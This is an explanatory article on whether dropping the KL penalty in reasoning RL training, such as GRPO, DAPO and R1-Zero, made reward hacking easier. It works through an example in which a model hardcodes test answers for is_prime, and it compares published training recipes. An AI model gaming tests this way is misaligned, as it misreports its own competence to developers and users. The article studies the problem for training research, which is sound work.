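# Dropping the KL Penalty in Reasoning Reinforcement Learning, and Whether It Made Reward Hacking Easier

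## The KL penalty and training on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model by having it write responses, scoring each response with a number called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For years, developers who applied RL to language models also included a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When developers began training models on mathematics and code, with rewards that a program computes, many dropped the penalty or made it very small. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on training methods, Lambert says they did this so that models would learn better.

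Researchers disagree about whether dropping the KL penalty also made it easier for models to earn reward without doing the task. Some think the penalty kept models from using strange strategies, while others think it could never do so once a strategy earned full reward. Both views rely on the same small body of mathematics.

### Policies, verifiable rewards and reward hacks

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiply those probabilities along a response y and you get the probability of the whole response, π(y). In the vocabulary of RL the model is a policy: a rule that says how likely each possible action is, where an action can be a single token or an entire response. Training changes these probabilities. (They all depend on the prompt, which the formulas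 below leave out.)

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example from mathematics, in which the program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. For code, the program is typically a test suite. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The main alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human judgements to predict how good a response is.

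Suppose the prompt asks for a function `is_prime(n)`, and the test suite calls it on 2, 7, 9 and 15. One response tests for divisors properly. Another contains a single line:

`return n in (2, 7)`

It passes all four tests and receives the full reward. This is a reward hack, or exploit, which is a response that earns the reward without doing the intended task. It is also a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, but not every false positive is a hack. A third response might carelessly check divisibility by only 2 and 3. It would also pass the four tests despite being wrong (it treats 25 as prime), but nobody would call it a hack. All three responses receive a reward of 1, and training uses only that number.

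Developers chose verifiable rewards partly to avoid reward hacking. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an RL system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, cites reward hacking as the usual problem with reward models and instead uses a rule that compares final answers with the correct ones. Lambert likewise considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation. That seems right for *DAPO*, whose developers rewrote the problems so that every answer is an integer, but a test suite with four cases is a weaker check.

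### The two directions of KL divergence

Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model. The KL divergence between them comes in two versions, which differ in whose responses the average runs over:

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

forward KL: KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average, over responses y from π₀, of log( π₀(y) / π(y) )

Both are zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Papers differ in how they label the two formulas. Tang and Munos (2025) call the second one "reverse" in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

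A hypothetical example shows how much the reverse and forward KL can differ. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million responses, and training raises that to one in two without changing the relative proportions of the other responses. The reverse KL is then about 6.2 (in natural logarithms), because half of the new model's responses are ones the reference model almost never writes. The forward KL is only about 0.69, since the reference model's usual responses have become just half as likely. If the exploit takes over completely, the reverse KL rises only to 13.8, but the forward KL becomes infinite because the new model never produces the reference model's usual responses.

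The standard penalty is the reverse KL, partly because it is easier to compute. It is averaged over responses that the model in training has already written, so a developer only has to look up their probabilities under the reference model. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh make a similar point about approximating distributions in general, where the version that averages over one's own model is easier to optimise. The two penalties also have different effects. Forward KL, as Shah and colleagues explain, tends to keep probability spread over everything the reference model might write, which lowers performance, while reverse KL lets the model concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward responses. Under reverse KL, the model can abandon old habits without penalty, but in Lambert's description it is penalised for putting probability where the reference model would not.

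### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over responses from π, r(y) is the reward and β, the penalty weight, sets the price of divergence. At β = 0 there is no penalty. The policy that maximises this expression has a closed form, and the derivation takes three steps. It appears in many places; the version here follows Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

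Both terms are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The expression π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z, and divide by it:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π⋆ turns the objective into

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

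The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. The probability it gives each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Much of the later argument depends on two properties of this formula. First, a response with low prior probability needs a large multiplier to become likely. Second, the multiplier depends only on the reward, so two responses with equal reward keep the same relative odds as under the reference model. For example, if the reference model was a hundred times more likely to write a real primality test than the one-line lookup, the optimum preserves that ratio for any positive β.

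At β = 0 the guarantee disappears. Dymetman points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that always passes the verifier is equally good. A policy that repeats a single accepted response scores the same as one that produces all accepted responses in the same proportions as the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all rejected responses removed. In theory, then, a tiny penalty and no penalty are different objectives. It is less clear how far this holds in practice, because the derivation assumes that training can reach any distribution, and a neural network cannot. Dymetman argues that when the network cannot represent the filtered model, pushing β towards zero makes it concentrate on a few accepted responses.

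β can also change during training. Lambert recounts that the first work to apply RL from human feedback to language models set a target KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% per update to track it. Later, practitioners returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates the KL divergence from the responses it has. The three common estimators come from a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Let w = π₀/π be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The estimators are:

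| Estimator | Formula | Quality as an estimate of reverse KL | Average gradient if code differentiates it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | right on average, very noisy | zero |
| k2 | ½(log w)² | slightly off, less noisy | that of reverse KL |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | right on average, less noisy | that of forward KL |

The k1 estimator applies the definition of KL divergence to a single sample, and it can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. The k3 estimator adds a term, w − 1, that averages to zero and cancels much of the noise. In Schulman's test on two nearby normal distributions, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, compared with 1.42 times for k3. According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the model whose divergence one is measuring.

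The problem is in the last column of the table. An optimiser changes the parameters using the penalty's gradient, not its value, and Tang and Munos showed that an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient. The KL divergence depends on π through both the log-ratio and which responses get sampled, but automatic differentiation of the estimate accounts only for the log-ratio. For k1, the resulting gradient is just noise around zero. For k3, it pulls π towards the reference model, but this is the pull of the forward KL, and it comes entirely from the term Schulman added to reduce noise.

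### GRPO, step by step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind much of RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, but used it with a learned reward model. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares answers to the same prompt with one another.

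For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DAPO*. The verifier or reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers to the `is_prime` prompt pass, the honest function and the lookup. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal (*DAPO* discards such groups and samples replacements). A lone success among 16 answers gets +3.87. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare passing answer, whether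 it is a real solution or an exploit.

Next comes the update itself. GRPO usually gets several gradient steps out of one batch of answers, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. For each token the algorithm computes ρ, the token's probability under the model as it now stands divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The token contributes the smaller of two quantities to the objective:

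ρ · A  and  clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

Here clip() keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε often set to 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, so its gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. If a developer takes only one gradient step per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did, ρ equals 1 at that step and the clip has no effect.

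Finally GRPO subtracts β times the k3 estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, token by token.

### Penalty in the reward or penalty in the loss

Before GRPO, practitioners usually subtracted the KL term from the reward, so that each token's reward became its score minus β · log(π/π₀). GRPO instead adds the term to the loss, which the optimiser differentiates. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a convenience that keeps the penalty out of the advantage calculation, but moving the term also changes how the model trains.

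*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that when the KL penalty is in the reward, its effect on each token's update depends on the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. When the penalty is in the loss, its effect depends only on the token's own log-ratio, even when the code computes the KL at each token exactly. If an exploit begins with ordinary-looking reasoning and then makes one very unlikely move, a penalty in the reward discourages both the move and the reasoning that led to it, whereas a penalty in the loss acts only on the move.

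GRPO compounds this with the gradient problem, since it differentiates k3. Its penalty therefore pulls as the forward KL does, and in the one-in-a-million case above the forward KL was the cheap one until the exploit had taken over almost entirely. Tang and Munos derive the optimum that belongs to a forward penalty:

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is still the prior probability times a factor that depends only on the reward, so equally rewarded responses keep their odds here too. The factor is a different one, however, and the formula covers only responses treated as single units. For sequences of tokens, they show, the k3 loss does not correspond to the gradient of any sequence-level divergence.

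Shah and colleagues tested the combinations by training the openly available models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient. It became unstable at several values of β with k1 in the loss, and partly or completely collapsed with k3 in the reward. Training was also stable with k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, but the results were worse. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 61.3% on a held-out mathematics test with k3 in the loss, compared with 64.0% with k1 in the reward. On college physics, it scored 42.9% and 50.8% respectively. In both stable setups, accuracy on the mathematics test rose as β fell.

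Zhang and Ba draw the opposite lesson about placement. They argue that because reasoning traces are long and verifiable rewards are reliable, it does not help to penalize each token for the divergence of the tokens after it, and that the penalty belongs in the loss with a corrected estimator. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the main comparison in Shah and colleagues changes both the placement and the direction of the KL, and so cannot show which change did the damage. Neither paper reports a count of reward exploits. Their work does show that "trained with a KL penalty" can refer to several different procedures, one of which (k1 in the loss) applies no penalty on average.

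### Clipping is a separate restraint

GRPO thus contains two easily confused comparisons with another model. The KL penalty compares the model being trained with π₀, which normally stays fixed for the whole run, and so discourages total drift from the start. The clip compares it with the model that generated the current batch, which changes as training proceeds. The clip therefore limits how much the model changes on one batch but doesn't limit its total drift over many batches.

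*DAPO* keeps the clip and removes the penalty. It argues briefly that a model learning to reason at length will diverge greatly from its initial state anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *DAPO* also loosens the clip on one side, because a symmetrical band favours tokens that are already common. With ε = 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which doesn't limit its rise because a probability cannot exceed 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools on mathematical problems, follows *DAPO* in both changes and justifies removing the penalty as an aid to exploration.

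Steps of this size compound over batches. If the clip strictly limited how much a token's probability could rise in each batch, a token that starts at one in a million could reach one half after 72 batches with the upper limit at 0.2, or after 54 with *DAPO*'s 0.28, provided it appeared in the sampled answers and kept earning reward when it did. The clip is looser than that in practice, because updates to other tokens can push a probability past the limit.

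## Which reasoning recipes dropped the penalty and which kept it

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a KL penalty to train its R1 models, which set off a wave of open reasoning recipes in 2025. Most of the large open recipes that followed left the penalty out. Their developers gave several reasons, and few tested the choice.

### DeepSeek's settings

*DeepSeekMath* set the KL penalty weight β to 0.04 and used a learned reward model. About a year later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards from answer checkers and test cases. R1-Zero-style training, named after that model, starts RL directly from a pretrained base model, without supervised fine-tuning. People often assume that R1-Zero also had no KL penalty.

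R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a coefficient of 0.001 and says DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the reference model changed 25 times before the end. DeepSeek used the same two settings in the first RL stage of R1 and for a smaller R1-Zero, built on Qwen2.5-32B, that later recipes use as a baseline. The mistaken assumption that R1-Zero had no penalty may come from a lack of information. In March 2025, *DAPO* suggested that the R1 paper had probably omitted details other groups needed to reproduce its results.

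Still, 0.001 is a very small weight. Take a prompt that the model cannot solve honestly, where the only response that passes is an exploit the reference model writes once in a million tries. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formulas of the previous section give the exploit's share of responses at the optimum:

| β | Multiplier exp(1/β) | Exploit's share, reverse KL | Exploit's share, forward KL |
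|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.04 | about 72 billion | over 99.99% | 96% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | practically 100% | 99.9% |

The last column matters because GRPO's penalty, as usually coded, pulls in the forward direction. In this example only the heaviest weight, applied in the reverse direction, keeps the exploit rare. (The figures are a rough guide. They treat each response as a single unit, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which changes the effective weight.)

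Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty further. If each stretch of 400 steps reached its optimum under reverse KL, the first would multiply the probability of a passing response by exp(1/β) before rescaling, and each later stretch would multiply the previous result by exp(1/β) again. After 26 stretches, the result would match a single run with β divided by 26, or about 0.00004. Real training probably doesn't reach the optimum in 400 steps, but the replacements still weakened the penalty, because late in training it applied only to R1-Zero's distance from a recent version of itself, however far it had already moved from the base model.

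The clip was also loose, at least for R1. In the first RL stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold on one batch before the clip cut off its gradient. A token that starts at one in a million could then pass one half in 6 batches, compared with 72 at ε = 0.2. DeepSeek says that a low clip value discards the gradients of many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one risks instability.

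In R1's second RL stage, DeepSeek mixed in learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used the learned rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The paper mentions no increase in the KL penalty and says that most settings stayed as they were in the first stage.

DeepSeek had replaced reference models before, in the iterative version of GRPO described in *DeepSeekMath*. That version sets the reference model to the current model at the start of each round, when it also retrains the reward model. Two other 2025 recipes, ProRL (for unusually long RL runs) and RPG (a family of policy-gradient methods built around the KL term), also keep a penalty and reset its reference model. The penalty from a fixed reference grows as the model drifts away from it during training, and resetting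 the reference to the current model returns the penalty to zero.

### Recipes with no penalty

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open R1-Zero-style recipe from StepFun and Tsinghua University, presents the best-tested case for removing the penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared training with the KL term in the reward, with the KL term in the loss, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average score over two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test, and its responses grew longer. Leaving out the KL loss also worked better on a Llama 3.1 model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning. The researchers add that the penalty slowed training, used computation and added a setting to tune.

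Their recipe also makes one policy update per batch, so the clip has no effect. Training remained stable without either of GRPO's two restraints, the KL penalty and the clip.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects biases in how the algorithm weights long responses and hard prompts. They dropped the KL penalty throughout (β = 0), arguing that a rule-based verifier removes the original reason for it. They also note that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation, and cite Hu and colleagues for the claim that it may improve performance.

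*DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. It tests its other changes by adding them one at a time to a GRPO baseline, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rises from 30 to 50. No row in that comparison isolates the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much removing the penalty contributed.

*Magistral* (2025), on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, makes the related argument that under GRPO the model diverges substantially from the reference model with or without a penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model isn't worth the computation. It cites no test of this.

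*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a Chinese open model with 355 billion parameters. Its objective for training agents on web search and software engineering compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and has no KL term. The report doesn't discuss the omission where it presents this objective. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, also removes the KL loss, describing this as common practice and citing *GLM-4.5*, *DAPO*, and Liu and colleagues. It reports that removing the loss did not lead to over-optimisation, but it includes no matched run with the penalty for comparison.

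Sometimes teams drop the penalty because of hardware limits alone. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, was built by a team with two H100 processors, which did not have enough memory for both the model and the reference copy needed to compute the penalty.

These recipes rely heavily on one set of ablations by Hu and colleagues. Among these recipes, only theirs directly compared runs with and without the penalty, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and reasoning problems with checkable answers. Mistral's developers built on *DAPO*, Liu and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues. *Olmo 3* cites two of those three, and Liu and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues.

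### Recipes that kept it

The Allen Institute used a penalty until recently. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the institute's previous generation of models, gives β = 0.1 for a final run on verifiable rewards, a hundred times DeepSeek's value for R1-Zero. The institute's 2024 recipe, Tülu 3, also kept a penalty. The evidence for Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is second-hand. Hu and colleagues name it along with DeepSeek-R1 as a reasoning model that uses some form of KL regularisation.

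*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied R1-Zero-style training to a range of open base models, has a KL term in its objective. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) kept the KL weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*.

The largest of them, *Ring-Zero* (2026), scaled the approach to a trillion parameters and used a penalty against a frozen reference model in its first RL stage to stabilise training. It also loosened the other restraint, clipping. A base model rarely writes out derivations step by step, so the tokens that begin such reasoning have very low probability, and ordinary clipping would discard the gradient for many of them just as they started to become common. *Ring-Zero* caps the weight given to each of these tokens but keeps its gradient.

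Developers who loosen one restraint may tend to keep another. DeepSeek nearly disabled the clip for R1 but kept a small KL penalty. *DAPO* and *Magistral* dropped the penalty and kept a clip, though they raised its upper limit. Hu and colleagues used neither, but they updated only once per batch, so every update used fresh responses. These restraints may partly substitute for one another in keeping training stable, though only a penalty against a fixed reference discourages total drift.

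Of the recipes that kept the penalty, only *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalytic materials, gives exploits as a reason. It penalizes departures from its fine-tuned starting model to prevent damage to its language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". But its formula places the k1 estimator directly in the loss, where, as Tang and Munos showed, it applies no penalty on average. *CatalyticMLLM* claims that the term constrains drift and improves stability in practice. If so, either the implementation differs from the formula or the improvement has some other cause.

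The main recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | β | Reason given | Comparison with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | None specific to the value | None given |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, for R1-Zero | 0.001, reference reset every 400 steps | None specific to the value | None given |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 0.1 | None specific to the value | None given |
| Hu and colleagues | 0 | Faster learning, longer responses, less computation and tuning | Yes, on a 7B model and a Llama 3.1 model |
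| Liu and colleagues, for Dr. GRPO | 0 | Rule-based rewards make it unnecessary; saves memory and computation | None; they cite Hu and colleagues |
| *DAPO* | 0 | The model diverges anyway | None given |
| *Magistral* | 0 | The model diverges anyway; cost of the reference copy | None given |
| *GLM-4.5*, for agents | No KL term | None given | None given |
| *Olmo 3* | 0 | Common practice | None, but reports no over-optimisation |
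| *Aryabhata 2* | 0 | Two models did not fit in memory | None given |
| *Ring-Zero*, first stage | Above 0 | Stability | None given |

### Speed, length and memory

The claim that the penalty slows learning has fairly good support. Besides the ablation in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Shah and colleagues found that accuracy on their mathematics test rose as β fell. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With a larger β, the model gained more performance per unit of divergence from the reference model, but it diverged less and so improved less in a fixed number of steps. On this evidence, a developer with a limited number of training steps has a reason to drop the penalty.

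The comparisons between finished models on these papers' first pages provide less of the evidence. The 32-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, against 47.0 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the same base model, in a tenth of the training steps. But R1-Zero had a penalty of only 0.001, with resets, and the two recipes also differ in algorithm, data and reward. Their steps may also differ in size, since Open-Reasoner-Zero uses 8,192 responses per update and DeepSeek used 512 for the original R1-Zero.

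A KL penalty favors shorter reasoning because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. When the penalty is part of the reward, a long response in an unfamiliar style is penalized more than a short one in the same style. R1-Zero-style training is meant to produce long responses in a style the base model rarely uses, so it makes sense that responses grew more in the run without a penalty. But length has other causes. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO's way of averaging over tokens makes wrong answers longer, so length alone is poor evidence of better reasoning.

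A small penalty may reduce performance very little. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with 0.04, which it describes as the original default. The smaller weight did better on three of four measures (for example, 56.3 against 53.9 on image classification) and slightly worse on the fourth. With the larger weight, the model's responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps before returning to normal. This appears to be one run at each setting, so the episode could be chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that a larger penalty always makes training more stable.

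*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a case where a penalty helped. Small models trained from scratch with GRPO collapsed when β was zero and the reward came only at the end of an attempt, with their error rising over training instead of falling. With β = 0.04, GRPO was stable. But these models had no earlier version worth staying close to, so the penalty compared each one with the version that had just generated the batch. That kind of penalty limits each round of updates, as the clip does, so the result tells us little about a penalty against a fixed reference model.

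The most straightforward reason to drop the penalty is to save memory. The reference model needs no gradients or optimiser state, only a pass over every response to compute probabilities, but its weights still have to be stored. They take up 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each. *Magistral* calls keeping the reference model unjustified, while *Aryabhata 2* calls it impossible, presumably because a large company has enough hardware to store it.

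The remaining practical argument, that the model diverges anyway, is harder to reconcile with the others. A penalty that slows learning and shortens responses is restraining the model, but if the model diverges just as far with the penalty as without it, removing it should change little. Both can be true at different weights. A weight of 0.04 could slow learning noticeably while 0.001 does almost nothing. None of these recipes includes a measurement that would show the weight at which the penalty starts to restrain the model. That weight also matters for reward hacking, because removing a penalty of 0.001 could hardly have made many new exploits possible, whereas removing one of 0.1 might have.

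### Whether rule-based rewards make the penalty unnecessary

Liu and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument that rule-based rewards make the penalty unnecessary. A reward model is trained on responses from the reference model, or something close to it, and is less reliable on other kinds of response. The penalty therefore keeps the model in training within the region where the reward can be trusted. A rule-based verifier isn't trained on responses and applies the same rule to all of them, so distribution shift is no longer a concern and the penalty can be dropped.

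This argument is partly right, since a program that compares integers doesn't get worse at it when the model changes. But the conclusion also requires the rule to be correct on every response the model might come to write, and a fixed rule can still make mistakes.

The four-case test suite for `is_prime` accepts the one-line lookup. If one in a thousand of the reference model's passing programs is such a lookup, a pass means an honest attempt 99.9% of the time. If training shifts the model until half of its passing programs are lookups, a pass means an honest attempt only half the time. The tests are the same, but the mix of programs being tested has changed, which is what distribution shift means. The suite was good at catching mistakes by programmers who were trying to solve the problem, but it was never meant to catch lookups.

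The argument is therefore strongest where false positives are rare no matter what the model writes. *DAPO* almost meets this condition because its answers are integers, although a lucky guess still passes. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because their verifier handled those poorly. They are also right that extra reward terms give a model more to exploit. In *Magistral*, for example, a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.1. But their claim that a minimal reward leaves no room for hacking is too strong, because the test suite for `is_prime` gives only one bit per response and still accepts the lookup.

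Code is harder to check than integer answers. For *Magistral*, Mistral ran existing solutions against the available tests and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. Where the solutions agreed but none matched the expected output, it assumed the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the most common result. It generated new tests for problems that had too few and put them through the same process. It then ran each response on 20 randomly chosen tests. These repairs are sensible, but they make the "rule" for rewarding code partly a majority vote among earlier solutions. *DeepSeekMath* is more cautious and says nobody can ensure that a reward signal is always reliable, especially on complex tasks. It gives the example of a carefully annotated mathematics dataset in which about 20% of the labels were wrong.

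*Olmo 3* also drops the penalty in a case that Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't cover. Its rewards for mathematics, code and precise instructions come from verifiers, but its rewards for general chat come from another language model acting as a judge. Such a judge is a learned reward, and has the weakness that Liu and colleagues say the penalty exists to guard against. For chat, *Olmo 3* therefore has to rely on its own observation that nothing went wrong.

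DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen neural reward models hacked in large-scale RL, but it still kept a weak KL penalty. All this shows that rule-based rewards don't remove the original reason for wanting a penalty. Researchers disagree about whether a penalty would stop a model from adopting the lookup.

### How common the penalty still is

Removing the KL penalty was the usual choice for large open reasoning models in 2025, but it was never universal. Of the large open recipes published from March 2025 onwards, *DAPO*, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *Magistral*, *GLM-4.5* and *Olmo 3* all trained without it, while *Ring-Zero* used it in at least one stage as late as 2026. *Olmo 3* calls removal common practice, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes KL control as a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained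 models. Smaller and more specialised projects go both ways, and some appear to have taken a KL coefficient of 0.04 or 0.001 from an earlier paper without comment.

The only reliable evidence of whether a model was trained with a KL penalty is the configuration of its training run. Many papers print the KL term as part of the standard GRPO objective, but its coefficient β can still be zero. The choice of training library isn't reliable evidence either. *DAPO* ran on verl, a widely used open library, with no penalty, while *Target Policy Optimization* used verl with a KL weight of 0.001 for its runs on grade-school mathematics. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that verl uses reverse KL by default, but this describes the kind of divergence and doesn't show whether the penalty is on. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) used the GRPO trainer from TRL, Hugging Face's library, with the coefficient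 at 0.0, and labelled this "pure outcome-based RL". That setting was chosen for its experiments and may not be TRL's default, and defaults also change between versions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the penalty weight they use in reasoning training for their closed models, or whether they use a penalty at all. *DAPO* pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of o1 left out the key details of its training. When one of these companies reports that a model has exploited its tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the company trained it with a strong penalty, a very weak one or none.

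## The case that dropping the penalty made exploits easier to reach

On this view, the KL penalty matters most while an exploit is still rare. The model happens to write a strange response, the verifier passes it, and the update makes it more likely. The penalty discourages each further increase, and nothing else in the objective does. This claim is about the course of training, so it could be true even if a long enough run would end in the same place with or without the penalty.

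### From one lucky sample to a habit

A model might write a particular exploit once in a million responses on prompts it cannot solve honestly. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps of 512 responses each). If the same exploit worked on every prompt, the model would write it about five times in a run of that size, even if training never made it more likely.

Until the exploit appears, every answer in the group fails and all the advantages are zero. Then one group of 16 contains it. When k of n answers pass, GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of

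√( (n − k) / k )

If the exploit is the only pass in a group of 16, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, and each of the other 15 answers gets about −0.26. The formula uses only the number of passes, so a lone success gets the same advantage whether the model writes it one time in a million or one time in twenty. When half the group passes, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.

The penalty does nothing at this point. Over a whole response it is β · log(π/π₀), which is zero if the response is still as likely as it was at the start. The penalty depends on how much more likely a response has become, not on how rare it was, so even a large β does not penalize the first reinforcement.

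From the second appearance on, the penalty starts to count. Suppose each appearance raises the exploit's probability elevenfold, the most that R1's clip allowed a token before cutting off its gradient. (Real steps are probably much smaller.) In each group, the exploit's advantage exceeds a failing answer's by 4.13. A penalty with the correct reverse-KL gradient reduces that lead as follows:

| Appearance | Exploit's probability beforehand | Average wait, in steps of 512 responses | Reduction at β = 0.001 | Reduction at β = 0.04 | Reduction at β = 0.1 |
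|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 in 91,000 | 180 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Third | 1 in 8,300 | 16 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Fourth | 1 in 750 | 1 or 2 | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The waits get shorter because a more likely response appears more often, and each appearance raises its probability again. If each appearance multiplies the exploit's probability by eleven, it goes from one in a million to common in about 2,100 training steps. If each appearance raised its probability by only 20%, this would take about 11,700 steps, longer than R1-Zero's whole run. Slowing an exploit down can therefore keep it from becoming common before a run of fixed length ends.

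But the reductions are small. At R1-Zero's weight of 0.001, the penalty never removes more than 0.2% of the exploit's lead in this table. Even at 0.1, it removes only 17% by the fourth appearance. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns a reward of 1 into a lead of 4.13 but leaves the penalty unchanged. Without that division, rewards of 0 and 1 would give a lead of 1, and a weight of 0.1 would remove 72% of it by the fourth appearance. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but its developers also dropped the KL penalty.

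So the argument has force only for the heavier weights.

### Why the response that is ahead pulls further ahead

On many prompts an honest solution can pass too, and the verifier gives it the same reward as the exploit. Which of them wins depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities. It uses a softmax, which exponentiates a score z for each option and divides by the total. If the options are whole responses, gradient ascent on the average reward changes each score in proportion to

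π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ )

where r̄ is the model's average reward. The factor π(y) is there because training reinforces a response only when the model writes it.

The scores of two responses with the same reward therefore rise at different speeds. If the honest `is_prime` function has a probability of 10% and the one-line lookup 1%, the honest function's score rises ten times as fast. By the time its weight, exp(z), has grown tenfold, the lookup's has grown by only about 10%, and the ratio between them has gone from 10:1 to 91:1. If the lookup starts ahead, its lead grows in the same way.

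A KL penalty counteracts this runaway effect. The response whose probability has grown the most gets the largest penalty, which pulls the ratio between the two responses back towards that of the reference model. Without a penalty, early luck can decide which response the model learns. Suppose both responses start with a probability of one in a thousand, and the lookup is sampled first, as the only success in its group. It gets an advantage of 3.87, becomes more likely than the honest function, and is then more likely to be sampled again.

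However, where honest solutions start out much more common than the exploit, dropping the penalty lets them displace it, while a penalty would help preserve the exploit's share. The case for the penalty is therefore strongest on hard prompts, where honest solutions are so rare that even an unusual exploit can be more common.

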